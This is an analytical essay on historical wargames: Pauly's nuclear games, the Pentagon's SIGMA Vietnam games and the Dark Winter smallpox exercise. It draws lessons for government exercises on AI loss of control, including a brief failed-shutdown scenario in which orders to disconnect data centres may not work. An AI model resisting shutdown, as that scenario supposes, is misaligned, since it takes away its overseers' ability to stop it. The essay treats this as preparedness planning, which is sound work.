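The board's report is weaker proof than the Archive suggests. It was an American judgement about Soviet thinking, qualified with "may". Evidence of Soviet military precautions would not settle the matter either, since a prudent general raises readiness when a rival holds a large exercise nearby, whether or not he expects war. Records of Soviet leaders discussing an imminent attack that week would be far more convincing. But organisers can learn from the case without knowing the answer. Rehearsing a dangerous decision can look like preparing to take it, and a rehearsal looks more alarming when it includes the people who would decide in a real crisis.

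### How senior players behaved

Two American exercises are a small sample. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 politico-military wargames that Americans played between 1958 and 1972, many with senior officials and officers. Players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. To find out why, Pauly searched the organisers' records of long discussions in which players defended their decisions, looking for five kinds of reason. Ludvik (2019) gives the counts in *Article Review 120*.

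| Reason players gave for holding back | Games in which it came up | Games in which it was the only reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of nuclear retaliation | 12 | 5 |
| No military need | 9 | 1 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 | 0 |
| Moral objections | 2 or 3 (Ludvik gives both) | 0 |
| Fear of setting a precedent | 1 | 0 |

Ludvik concludes that these players mostly lacked a moral taboo against nuclear weapons, since people who felt one would have talked about it. That is reasonable, but officials in a professional setting may prefer practical arguments even when they have moral doubts.

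He finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In a 1972 game called Epsilon, players said that nuclear weapons had no real role in such a limited conflict, and also that using them might lead to escalation. Pauly counted only the fear of escalation, when he could have counted both. In another game, Detex, the organisers deliberately made small nuclear weapons attractive and low in risk, but the players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. Pauly coded that case as ambiguous, but the players seem to have judged that the weapons would not work.

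The differences between scenarios are a larger problem. Pauly's appendix describes one game only as a "Poland crisis". If Soviet troops in that game were putting down a revolt, as they had in Hungary in 1956, nobody would expect an American president to use nuclear weapons, and the players' restraint would mean little. Restraint in a game that begins with a Soviet invasion of West Germany would mean much more. The count of 26 gives both kinds of game equal weight. The players also knew that nobody would die, which could have made them either bolder or more willing to display good judgement in front of colleagues.

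Pauly found that senior players were much more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. An organiser who recruits students to find out what a cabinet would do will therefore probably get the wrong answer. Players' professions matter too. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of 1950s games at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back.

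These studies show how different people play, not what playing does to them. Pauly's officials may have been just as cautious before the game. Their caution is also hard to square with Proud Prophet, where the most senior players of all went to general war. The Proud Prophet players may have escalated because they were following prepared policies, whereas players who are free to improvise can refuse to escalate. That is a guess, because so much of the Proud Prophet report is still secret.

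### Whether playing changes minds

The best testimony that games change people comes from the early 1960s, when Schelling ran crisis games about Berlin at Camp David. He recalled decades later that players were so absorbed that they had to readjust to ordinary life afterwards. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that the crisis showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". His remark is stronger evidence than most memoirs because he made it at the time and hadn't designed the games. But it shows only that the games felt familiar in a crisis, not whether they changed anyone's decisions.

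Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued in a podcast (Hoover Institution, 2024) that games influence people who have not yet formed an opinion, and that the ones senior officials played earlier in their careers have an outsized effect. The Berlin games reached officials before they had settled on a policy, but senior officials who had already chosen a course in Vietnam rejected the results of the SIGMA games.

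If she is right, Reagan was a poor candidate for conversion. He had feared nuclear weapons for years, and before he took office his advisers wondered whether he would order retaliation even if Soviet missiles were on their way. He announced Star Wars in March 1983, three months before Proud Prophet. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had depressed him. Then came Able Archer and the reports of Soviet alarm, which his administration first dismissed and later took more seriously. He moved slowly towards détente, and Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 gave him a willing partner. Because so many influences pushed him in the same direction, we can't tell from a memoir how much one afternoon in the Situation Room changed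 him. Organisers could measure such an effect by asking players the same written questions before and after a game, and putting those questions to a similar group that did not play.

Using stand-ins weakens the case further. Rogers and Helms learned whatever Ivy League taught about deciding under attack, but neither would ever have to make the decision. President Jimmy Carter took part himself in Ivory Item, an October 1977 exercise that simulated a missile attack on the United States and also included Brown. A document collection from the National Security Archive shows that Carter thought too many people were on the line, and that his national security adviser's military aide recalled everybody's assistant being there. It was useful for a president to discover this before a real attack.

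Stand-ins can reveal some of the same problems if somebody is watching for them. CIA observers at Ivy League noticed that staff had overloaded Rogers with intelligence reports that should never have reached a president. Richard Schweiker, the health secretary, took part in Nine Lives as a designated successor and had trouble understanding the briefing on the war plan, even though he had served on the armed services committees of both houses of Congress. A stand-in could not have revealed his difficulty. The observers concluded that most successors would need a lot of teaching very quickly.

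### The cost of rank

Senior players may also narrow what an exercise explores. Junior colleagues are unlikely to tell a defence secretary that his opening move was foolish, and a rule like Ivy League's "no fault" makes it easy for them to stay quiet. A minister who tries out a reckless option may worry that officials will take it for policy or that someone will leak it, and so may find it safer to follow the existing plan. Weinberger and Vessey's conduct in Proud Prophet fits this pattern but doesn't prove it, because a game may need to test the existing plan. Pauly's comparison with students doesn't settle it either, because a player who is rightly cautious about nuclear war does not necessarily lack ideas.

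A control team could test for narrowing with little extra work by having deputies play the scenario first and write down every option they considered, then having their ministers play it without seeing the list. If the ministers raised far fewer options, rank might be the reason. One pair of runs would not be enough to tell, because the Los Alamos game came out differently when new players used the same scenario. But even one pair would give the control team a list of ideas to show the ministers at the debrief.

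Schneider's argument favours starting exercises on AI loss of control soon, while many of the officials who would manage a crisis have yet to make up their minds. The most useful players are probably deputies and duty officials from several professions, who are likely to hold senior posts when a crisis comes. Ministers should join for decisions only they can make, such as cutting off computing power. Engineers should brief them first on what each order would do and which options are not available in practice. Language models cannot replace either group because, as an April 2026 War on the Rocks article points out, their play yields data about language models. Organisers should tell other governments and the large cloud companies beforehand, because anyone who learned that a cabinet was discussing how to disconnect data centres might reasonably mistake the exercise for a real crisis.

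## Why correct warnings about Vietnam were not acted on

Between 1962 and 1967, as the United States was drawn into the Vietnam War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a series of war games about it at the Pentagon, called SIGMA. In the games, American officials bombed North Vietnam, watched it send more troops south, and ended up in a longer war than they had planned. The real war took much the same course after President Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing in March 1965. Several of his closest advisers had played in the games, yet historians have found little sign that the results changed any major decision.

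### How the games worked

The Joint War Games Agency, part of the Joint Chiefs' staff, designed SIGMA as a series of politico-military wargames. Each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to prepare and run, according to *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024). Jacob Ganz, who manages Jacquelyn Schneider's wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, counts ten games, and the institution's collection covers six. Schneider's team has not found the 1963 game, scheduled for 31 October, so it can't count as a warning.

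The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* covers the first of two games in 1964, played from 6 to 9 April by three teams of about 15 players. Blue represented the United States and South Vietnam, red represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist insurgents in the South), and yellow represented China. Ganz described the routine in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion with historians of the war. Each team read a scenario and sent the control team written messages describing its military and political actions. The controllers used their own judgement to decide the results, and in April 1964 they asked for only two moves. A game usually covered two to four months of simulated time and ended with a discussion among all players.

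The players' rank varied. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, accepted an invitation to the April 1964 game and sent a member of his staff to join the Chinese team, according to the catalogue entry for *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Max, March 23 1964* (Bundy, 1964). Other players in the series included Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, John McCone, the director of the CIA, and General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs that summer. The July 1965 game used officers from lieutenant colonel to major general and civilians of similar rank. Senior officials then watched and discussed a filmed summary, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* includes the separate critiques that the agency held for senior and working-level participants in September 1966.

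### What the players found

The 1962 game started in Laos, through which North Vietnam was moving men and supplies, and the fighting spread to Vietnam. Afterwards the red team said its aim "was to win even though it might take years", while the blue team had seemed to want only to avoid losing. The organisers concluded that any American troops sent into such a war would "be there for some time".

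In April 1964 the agency tested American plans for escalation. In the scenario, Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, flew to New York and showed the United Nations photographs of dead civilians, some of them faked. The final report concluded that escalation would need strong support from Congress and the public. It also raised the moral and legal questions of fighting an undeclared war.

The agency ran a second game that September, this time without a Chinese team. In it, the United States bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the insurgents, and Hanoi sent more troops south. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than ever, according to Robert Johnson, a former State Department official whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*.

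By July 1965 the real bombing had begun, and the blue team proposed sending about 250,000 more men to hunt down Viet Cong units. The games of 1966 and 1967 dealt mostly with how to bring Hanoi to negotiations, and blue players and controllers still argued over whether bombing would do that.

### Forecasts and scripts

According to a Hoover Institution summary (2024), the games gave the right dates for the start of the bombing and the landing of Marines at Da Nang, and predicted both the 500,000 troops the war would need and the unrest at home. These claims need to be considered separately, because the players produced some of the results and the control team wrote others.

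| Subject | In the games | Probable origin | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marines at Da Nang | Landing on 26 February 1965 | Opening scenario | Landing on 8 March 1965 |
| Effect of bombing | North Vietnam sends more troops south | Red team's choices and controllers' rulings | North Vietnam sent more troops south |
| Troop numbers | 250,000 more men in the July 1965 game | Blue team's proposal | About 500,000 by the end of 1967 |
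| Opinion at home | Escalation needs strong public support | Organisers' conclusion | Mass protests |

The Da Nang date is the most striking match but the least useful. Schneider showed the Hoover Institution audience an extract from the September 1964 game in which the date is 15 April 1965 and the blue team is reacting to the failure of air strikes earlier that month. A landing seven weeks before 15 April was probably part of the background that players received at the start. If so, no player decided on it, and the match shows only that Pentagon staff could guess what the Pentagon might do. The extract also mentions strikes on 2 April, whereas the real campaign began on 2 March, so the game's timing was close but not exact.

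The troop figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the July 1965 extract, the team proposes 250,000 troops, and 500,000 appears only as the more drastic choice that Hoover offered its audience. That game began on 26 July, two days before the president announced his own troop increase, so even an exact figure would have come too late to warn him.

The finding about bombing deserves more credit, and it rested on guesses about both North Vietnam's will and its capacity. American officials playing Hanoi decided that they would not give in, and the controllers ruled that the damage would not stop Hanoi from fighting on. Schneider told the panel that the organisers got most of this right because their "hunch" was correct, and that a hundred more runs might have ended differently.

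These hunches were fairly well informed. The RAND Corporation had interviewed about 145 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, and concluded that the insurgents were disciplined and saw the Americans as the successors to French colonial rule. Schneider says that some of the officials who commissioned this work or were briefed on it played on the red teams. She recalls that John McNaughton of the Pentagon played on the red side in both 1964 games. But Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in the region, places his briefing after the Gulf of Tonkin clashes of August 1964, so he could not have used it in the April game. The interviews may therefore have influenced the result of the September game, in which case that result did not independently confirm RAND's findings.

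Schneider and Ganz quote a 1964 remark by the game director that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment that air and commando raids could inflict. He was writing about the raids South Vietnam could then carry out, so we can infer little from it about the US Air Force.

### The case for heavier bombing

Mark Moyar, a military historian on the Hoover panel, thinks the games left out the option that mattered, the immediate heavy strikes that the Joint Chiefs wanted. The games dealt mostly with graduated pressure, in which the United States would bomb a little, signal that worse could follow, and wait for Hanoi to reconsider. Moyar argues that Hanoi took the small American reprisal after the Gulf of Tonkin clashes as a sign of weakness and stepped up the war. He also points to 1972, when the United States finally bombed heavily and North Vietnam agreed to a peace.

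Elliott replied that bombing did not break North Vietnamese morale and that people who thought they were defending their families fought harder. Some of her former colleagues at RAND had drawn the same lesson from the bombing of Germany. Ho Chi Minh did not expect to defeat the United States and told his people to fight until the Americans grew tired.

The example of 1972 is also a weak guide to 1965. By 1972 Washington was on better terms with China and was already withdrawing American troops from Vietnam. The agreement of January 1973 let North Vietnamese forces stay in the South, and Saigon fell two years later. In 1965 China was still North Vietnam's ally, and American officials remembered its intervention in Korea. Heavy bombing might have frightened Hanoi or brought in Chinese troops, and the 1964 results don't show which.

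Moyar has found a gap in the games rather than an error. The players do not seem to have shown that an all-out air campaign would fail, but they did examine the policy the president adopted, and their pessimism about it was justified. Moyar and the game's organisers agree that limited bombing was unlikely to work, but they disagree about what to do next. An official could take the September result as a reason to bomb much harder or as a reason not to bomb at all.

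### Who heard the warning

George Ball, the under secretary of state, took the war game as a reason not to bomb. In 1964 he asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks after a "recently played war game that demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". On 5 October he sent Rusk, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, a long memorandum with four options for the United States: continue as it was, take over the war, bomb the North or seek a political settlement.

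According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and the senior State Department official for East Asia, later recalled that the president requested this memorandum at a meeting on 3 October, but the president's diary has no record of such a meeting. Two weeks later William Bundy circulated a 42-page paper of his own, which did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments. Two of its five options involved military pressure on North Vietnam, and one of them resembled the policy that had failed in the September game. Officials did not formally discuss either paper until 7 November, four days after the president won the election.

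According to Schneider and Ganz, McCone also lost confidence in bombing after playing. But by April 1965 he was arguing that if American ground troops were going to fight, the air attacks on the North had to be much heavier. A player's change of mind after a game therefore doesn't reliably determine what he later recommends. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* describes how McCone lost his close relationship with the president over military tactics and resigned. Most of his analysts consistently maintained that bombing the North and sending troops to the South would not be enough to save the South.

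At least one other player seems to have applied the lesson in his government work. In February 1965 a deputy assistant secretary of state, who Schneider believes took part in 1964, wrote to William Bundy that fear of more bombing was unlikely to make Hanoi give way.

The objections came from people with more power. LeMay complained that the controllers had not given enough weight to air power. McGeorge Bundy thought the results too pessimistic. McNamara, who liked to settle questions with figures, said the games gave too much importance to human emotions and too little to calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the president.

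Robert Johnson believed that the president had "probably" read them, but the surviving papers do not settle this. The Joint War Games Agency's 199-page *Sigma II-64 final report* is in the National Security File at the Lyndon Johnson Presidential Library, as are the game documents from 1966, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS -- SIGMA I-‘66, Game Documentation, 9/66* (1966). This suggests that the report reached the president's security staff, but it is poor evidence that he read it.

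### Why the warning changed so little

Secrecy is a plausible reason the warnings were not acted on. The Pentagon classified the games, and officials held the September game while the president was campaigning on a promise not to send Americans to fight an Asian war. Congress authorised him to use force in August 1964, four months after the agency's staff had concluded that escalation would need strong support from Congress. If members had read the April report, they might have asked harder questions before they voted.

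But secrecy cannot explain the choices of McNamara, Bundy and Rusk, who knew about the results. Publicity does not guarantee that a government will act, either. Schneider and Ganz compare SIGMA with recent wargames about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which think tanks publish and members of Congress have played. Players in those games kept running short of munitions, but Schneider and Ganz wrote that, as of September 2024, the United States had not enlarged its stocks in response.

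The critics of the method had a better case. After two or three moves, a few officials' opinions about North Vietnam looked like a finding. The organisers knew about the problem in general, since the Pentagon's review of its early games, *Reflections on the JCS-ISA Cold War Games of 1962*, has a section on the limits of gaming. Several games with different players reached similar conclusions, which is some support for them. But the games were not fully independent, because the same agency ran them all, some red players returned, and blue kept choosing the same strategy.

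However, the administration's doubts about method were selective. Elliott described a second RAND study, in which Leon Gouré claimed that air power was wearing down the Viet Cong and that villagers blamed the insurgents, not the Americans, when bombs fell on them. Several of Gouré's colleagues thought this dangerously wrong, but McNamara received regular briefings from him, and Elliott thinks McNamara badly wanted to believe them. Officials listened to an optimistic study whose evidence was disputed, so weak evidence alone can't be why they dismissed the games.

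The way the president took advice made it easy to ignore unwelcome results. H.R. McMaster, a retired general who wrote a history of these decisions, told the panel that the president distrusted the advisers he had inherited from John F. Kennedy and made many decisions over lunch with a handful of them. McNamara, who dominated that group, told the president in a recorded telephone call that he was taking a "divide and conquer" approach to the Joint Chiefs. The chiefs also had their own reasons to keep quiet. The head of the Navy had persuaded McNamara not to give the Pacific command to an Air Force officer. He later said he was ashamed that he had not opposed the strategy more forcefully.

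Schneider suspects that the games even helped to contain dissent. William Bundy later described the planning of spring 1964, when the April game took place, as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act before the election. The game kept some of those people occupied, but Bundy was describing the planning as a whole, so this is only a plausible reading. The neglect of the 1965 game is clearer. The president held his main meetings on troops on 21 and 22 July, before play started. Senior officials then cut their session on the results from a few hours to 30 minutes, and the game director complained about the cut in three paragraphs of his report.

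President Johnson seems to have known that the war would go badly, so a small circle does not fully explain the outcome either. Moyar argues that Johnson, probably more than McNamara, expected the war to be long, bloody and politically damaging. He went ahead because he thought withdrawal would be worse. Many of his advisers believed in the domino theory, which held that if South Vietnam became communist, its neighbours would follow, perhaps as far as Indonesia or Japan. For someone who believed that, a warning that the war would be terrible was no reason to stay out.

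The organisers did not help officials make this comparison. Schneider notes that most of the games assumed the domino theory without testing it. Players learned something about the consequences of fighting but almost nothing about those of leaving. The agency could have run a game that began with an American withdrawal and asked the players representing Thailand, Indonesia and China what they would do next.

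In 1964 Robert Johnson led a study group from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and the US Information Agency. Walt Rostow, then the State Department's head of policy planning, had ordered the study to test whether bombing would persuade Hanoi to give up the war rather than lose its industry. The September game was part of the work. Johnson's group concluded that the bombing would at best buy some time. It thought that the governments of South Vietnam and Laos might collapse in the middle of the escalation, and that political trouble at home could follow. But Johnson admitted that his group also could not suggest another strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. Rostow read the results and later became one of the war's leading supporters as the president's national security adviser.

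Policymakers rejected the political settlement on Ball's list because most of them expected it to lead quickly to a communist government in Saigon. Johnson said afterwards that they "felt that they had no alternative". Their expectation explains the decision better than secrecy or doubts about the method do. It also fits the behaviour of McNaughton, who could accept that the war might be lost and still favour fighting it. On hearing RAND's findings, he reportedly said that, if they were true, the United States was fighting on the wrong side. Yet, as McMaster tells it, he also argued that losing would be acceptable if the world could see that America had tried, like a good doctor whose patient had an incurable disease.

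An exercise on AI loss of control could easily produce a warning as hard to use as SIGMA's. Suppose players go through the failed-shutdown scenario and the after-action report says that the government can't rely on shutdown orders. A minister could agree and still leave the plan unchanged. The report should go to a named person, such as the minister who would sign the order, before a particular decision, such as her approval of the national plan in March. It should also give her an alternative, such as requiring cloud companies to keep an up-to-date list of the machines running the most capable models and to practise disconnecting them in stages. The control team should have players try that alternative too and record its drawbacks, so that the minister can compare it with the existing plan.

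## How Dark Winter shaped smallpox policy, and the risk of preparing for the scenario

Four American organisations ran Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise, in June 2001. Officials took it seriously, whereas those who disliked the SIGMA results had found them easy to ignore. Dark Winter's designers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney that September. By the end of 2002 the United States had ordered enough vaccine for its whole population and planned to vaccinate up to 10 million health and emergency workers against a disease that no longer existed in nature. It is hard to tell how much the exercise influenced these decisions, because the attacks of 11 September 2001, the anthrax letters and the approach of war in Iraq all pushed policy in the same direction.

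### Three meetings

Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of the people who caught it and caused some 300 million deaths in the twentieth century. The United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories, one American and one Russian, kept official stocks of the virus. The Soviet Union had also made it into a weapon, and nobody knew where all of that material had gone.

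John Hamre had the idea for the exercise, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. He had dealt with the Solar Sunrise intrusions at the Pentagon and by then headed the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, both physicians at Johns Hopkins, wrote and ran it with two colleagues from ANSER, a research institute. Twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Oklahoma governor Frank Keating played himself. Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, describes a conference table lit like a theatre stage, with several dozen observers watching from the dark.

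*Dark Winter* (2001), the exercise script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, begins on 9 December 2002, with Iraqi troops on the Kuwaiti border and 20 confirmed cases of smallpox in Oklahoma City. Attackers had released the virus in shopping malls in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania about eight days earlier. By the second meeting, on 15 December, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 deaths. By the third, on 22 December, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths. The vaccine had run out, and new supplies were at least four weeks away. Crowds had rioted at vaccination sites, and Texas had closed its border with Oklahoma. Near the end, three newspapers received letters demanding that American forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf.

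The script's figures show that officials caused part of the vaccine shortage. The country started with 12 million doses. At the first meeting, the players chose to vaccinate patients' contacts and the health and public safety workers in the affected states, and to set some doses aside for the armed forces, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). At the second meeting, they learned that political pressure had led officials to depart from that policy. Officials had sent a million doses to each of the first three states and half a million to each of twelve others, a total of 9 million. The armed forces had another 1.75 million, leaving 1.25 million.

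At the script's estimate of 100 contacts per patient, the 2,000 patients had only about 200,000 contacts. Real governors might well have demanded the same doses, and in the script contacts were hard to trace. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) reports that the players' decisions changed the scenario where possible. But the shift to wider vaccination came between meetings, so the players apparently had no chance to refuse it. If they had refused, the exercise might have taught more about how to ration a small stockpile and less about the need for a large one.

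### Ten new infections per case

The designers started the epidemic with 3,000 infected people and assumed that each would infect ten more. They based the ten on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, and wrote that it was not a definitive prediction. It was lower than the 13 to 20 players heard in a briefing. Later estimates from historical outbreaks mostly fall between about 3 and 6 for a population with no immunity and no controls. The table compares the script's projection with the same epidemic at five and three infections per case.

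| Generation of cases, and when it ends in the script | 10 per case | 5 per case | 3 per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, 17 December | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Second, 3 January | 30,000 | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| Third, 20 January | 300,000 | 75,000 | 27,000 |
| Fourth, 6 February | 3,000,000 | 375,000 | 81,000 |

Halving the assumed ten infections per case cuts the fourth generation to an eighth of its size. If a third of patients die, as in the script, that generation has a million deaths at ten infections per case, 125,000 at five and 27,000 at three, which would still be a national disaster.

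One could argue for a high number, since people travelled far more than in the 1960s and the designers assumed that only about 20 per cent of Americans were still immune. But the European average may have been high because some outbreaks spread inside hospitals, where staff and patients are in close contact. One German patient mentioned in the script infected 30 people without leaving his hospital room. The projection also kept multiplying by ten after officials had closed schools nationwide and distributed the whole stockpile, which should have slowed the virus at least a little.

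The assumed number of infections per case can decide the policy. Scardaville, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Public Health and National Security Planning* (2002) for offering the vaccine to the general public before any attack. He expected vaccinating everyone to kill about 300 people. If vaccinating everyone in advance prevented all the deaths in the fourth generation of cases, it would save lives on balance when the chance of an attack was higher than about 1 in 3,300 at ten infections per case, about 1 in 400 at five, or about 1 in 90 at three. A stockpile that officials could distribute quickly after an attack would prevent many of the same deaths, so the chance would have to be higher still for vaccinating everyone in advance to save lives on balance.

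People who repeated the projection tended to leave out its caveats. The script called the figures "highly speculative", and the advisers in the exercise expected to contain the epidemic and presented 3 million cases as the worst outcome. In October 2001, the Northern Nevada Business Weekly's wire story *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism* reported only a prediction that infections would rise tenfold every two to three weeks. Scardaville wrote that even a localised attack could kill a million or more people, citing scenarios such as Dark Winter as the basis in a footnote. The Center for Health Security now states on its page that the modelling inputs were fictional.

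### From the exercise to the stockpile

The sequence of events shows how quickly policy moved, and when.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 | The Clinton administration orders 40 million doses of new vaccine, due in 2004 |
| 22–23 June 2001 | Dark Winter |
| 23 July 2001 | Nunn testifies about it to a House hearing |
| 11 September 2001 | Al-Qaeda attacks New York and Washington |
| September 2001 | The designers brief Cheney |
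| About the start of October 2001 | The Bush administration moves the delivery date up to 2002 |
| October 2001 | Anthrax sent by post causes illness and deaths |
| 25 October 2001 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on Dark Winter |
| By March 2002 | The manufacturer Acambis is under contract for 209 million doses |
| 13 December 2002 | President George W. Bush announces the vaccination plan |

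Cheney's briefing is well documented. Pitt Med reports that he watched the tapes and asked for a briefing soon after 11 September. Nunn told senators about it under questioning, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2002). Randall Larsen of ANSER, another of the designers, told the wire reporter about a White House meeting with Cheney.

Dark Winter's effect is less certain. Pitt Med says the government ordered new vaccine "within the week", and Nunn thought the health department's action on vaccine was "probably an outgrowth of this kind of discussion". Both accounts come from people close to the exercise, and Nunn's is a guess. The wire story supports the timing, but it says the administration only sped up an order that its predecessor had placed before the exercise.

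Before 11 September, Dark Winter had brought its organisers one congressional hearing and plans for another in the Senate, and the vaccine was still due in 2004. After the attacks, the government brought the delivery date forward within weeks, and the health department's budget for bioterrorism rose from $305 million to $2.98 billion in a year. A tabletop exercise alone would probably not have caused these changes.

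The influence of the anthrax letters is harder to separate from Dark Winter's. They made biological attack a daily news story, and on 12 October Cheney said in a television interview that the cases "could be linked" to 11 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fla., N.Y. Exposures ‘Could Be Linked,’ Cheney Suggests* (2001). (The FBI eventually blamed an American army scientist.) Yet the largest purchase was for smallpox, not anthrax, and O'Toole told the senators that research on a better anthrax vaccine had been underfunded for years. The priority given to smallpox could reflect Dark Winter's influence, but there were also good reasons for it. Smallpox spreads from person to person and had no treatment, while doctors can treat anthrax with antibiotics if they catch it early.

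Most plausibly, the money and urgency came from the 11 September attacks, and Dark Winter helped make smallpox vaccine one of the top priorities. Without the exercise, the government would probably still have bought more vaccine, though perhaps later or in smaller amounts.

### The vaccination programme

The designers of Dark Winter supported buying vaccine but not injecting it into healthy people. In October 2001 O'Toole told the senators that she would not recommend vaccination without a clear threat, because the vaccine could cause serious side effects and there were more urgent uses for the money. Nunn thought a well-distributed stockpile would probably make mass vaccination unnecessary. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox and founded the Johns Hopkins centre, also opposed widespread vaccination. Scardaville drew the opposite conclusion from the same scenario. As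 with the SIGMA games, officials could not tell from a frightening result which remedy to choose.

*The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), a review by the Institute of Medicine, describes how the plan grew. In June 2002 the American government's advisory committee on immunisation recommended vaccinating only people who would deal directly with the first cases. Its chairman put the number at up to 20,000. By July, newspapers were reporting an official plan to vaccinate 500,000, and in October the committee endorsed that figure.

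The chairman gave a practical explanation for the change. The committee had first assumed that a few designated hospitals would take all smallpox patients, but hospitals did not want to be designated, and patients would go to the nearest emergency department anyway. Teams of about 100 at each of some 5,100 hospitals came to roughly 500,000 people. Paul Offit, who dissented, said the members had sensed that "the course was already set". Both accounts could be true, since the new arithmetic was sound and the government had already published the figure.

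The president's plan went much further than the committee had. It started with 500,000 volunteers and compulsory vaccination for some of the armed forces, then added up to 10 million health and emergency workers, and finally offered a new vaccine to members of the public who insisted on it.

Iraq accounts for much of this growth. Julie Gerberding, the CDC's director, said in October 2002 that there was no imminent threat but that the country was considering war and the context had "changed a bit". Officials named Iraq among the countries they suspected of holding the virus. After the invasion, American investigators found no direct evidence that Iraq had it.

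Dark Winter also made Iraq the main suspect. In the scenario, Washington had lifted sanctions and Baghdad had rearmed six months before the outbreak, and late in the exercise intelligence officials rated a defector's accusation "highly credible" despite having no forensic evidence. This probably made an Iraqi smallpox attack easier to imagine, but officials had suspected Iraq long before 2001. The Institute of Medicine does not mention the exercise in its account of the policy, and notes that little is known about the decisions at the highest level. The closest connection is Cheney, who reportedly wanted widespread vaccination in advance because he doubted that the health department could vaccinate people fast enough after an outbreak. A year earlier, he had watched a tape of the exercise, in which this happened.

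Officials had hoped to complete the programme's first phase in about 30 days, but by the end of 2003 fewer than 40,000 civilians had volunteered, about 8 per cent of the target of 500,000. In March 2003 the CDC reported inflammation of the heart and some heart attacks among people who had recently received the vaccine, and told people with heart disease not to volunteer. Many health workers were already reluctant because the government would not share the intelligence behind the plan, and some suspected that the plan had more to do with the war than with their safety. The Institute of Medicine concluded that this perception affected the programme.

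The smallpox programme drew money and staff time from other public health work. The government announced it without dedicated money and expected states to use the bioterrorism grants they had already received. State and local agencies complained that smallpox was absorbing much of the money meant for general preparedness, and Congress later supplied an extra $100 million. Staff who organised smallpox clinics also had less time to plan for anything else. Dark Winter was not the programme's only cause, but the programme shows how paying for a specific threat from a general budget can weaken other preparations.

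### Twelve scenarios out of fifteen

Planning can be narrow even when it draws on many scenarios. After 2001 the federal government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios to guide preparedness across the country, and used them to work out which capabilities agencies should have. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, and say that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats. The other three were an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane.

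The count alone doesn't prove that the government neglected natural disasters. Many capabilities, such as evacuating a city or caring for large numbers of injured people, are useful whatever the cause, and twelve explosion scenarios may add little to a single one. Planners should also include some attacks that are unlikely but would be catastrophic. The skew causes harm when planners choose between capabilities by counting how many scenarios each would help with. Equipment for detecting a chemical agent can then be chosen over boats for a flood because there are more chemical scenarios, without anyone having to argue that chemical attacks are more likely than floods.

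Dark Winter shows the same problem inside a single exercise. Its designers listed broad weaknesses, including hospitals with no spare capacity, confusion between state and federal powers, and leaders who knew little about epidemics. The vaccine shortage was the easiest to fix because the government could buy more doses. Adding hospital capacity would have taken years of spending in a mostly private system that aims to keep its beds full, and clarifying state and federal powers would have required governors and the president to agree. When one product would have stopped the disaster in a scenario, buying it can easily make officials feel that they have responded.

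### The case for the exercise

The stockpile still gives real protection. O'Toole told the Senate that enough vaccine, if officials could distribute it quickly, would take smallpox "off the table" as a weapon of mass destruction. An attacker who knows that the target country can vaccinate everyone has less reason to use the virus. The stockpile is also a kind of insurance, so the absence of an attack since 2001 doesn't show that buying it was a mistake. Stockpiling also had a benefit that nobody at Dark Winter had planned for. In 2022 the United States used a newer smallpox vaccine, which the government had helped develop for the stockpile, against mpox, a related virus.

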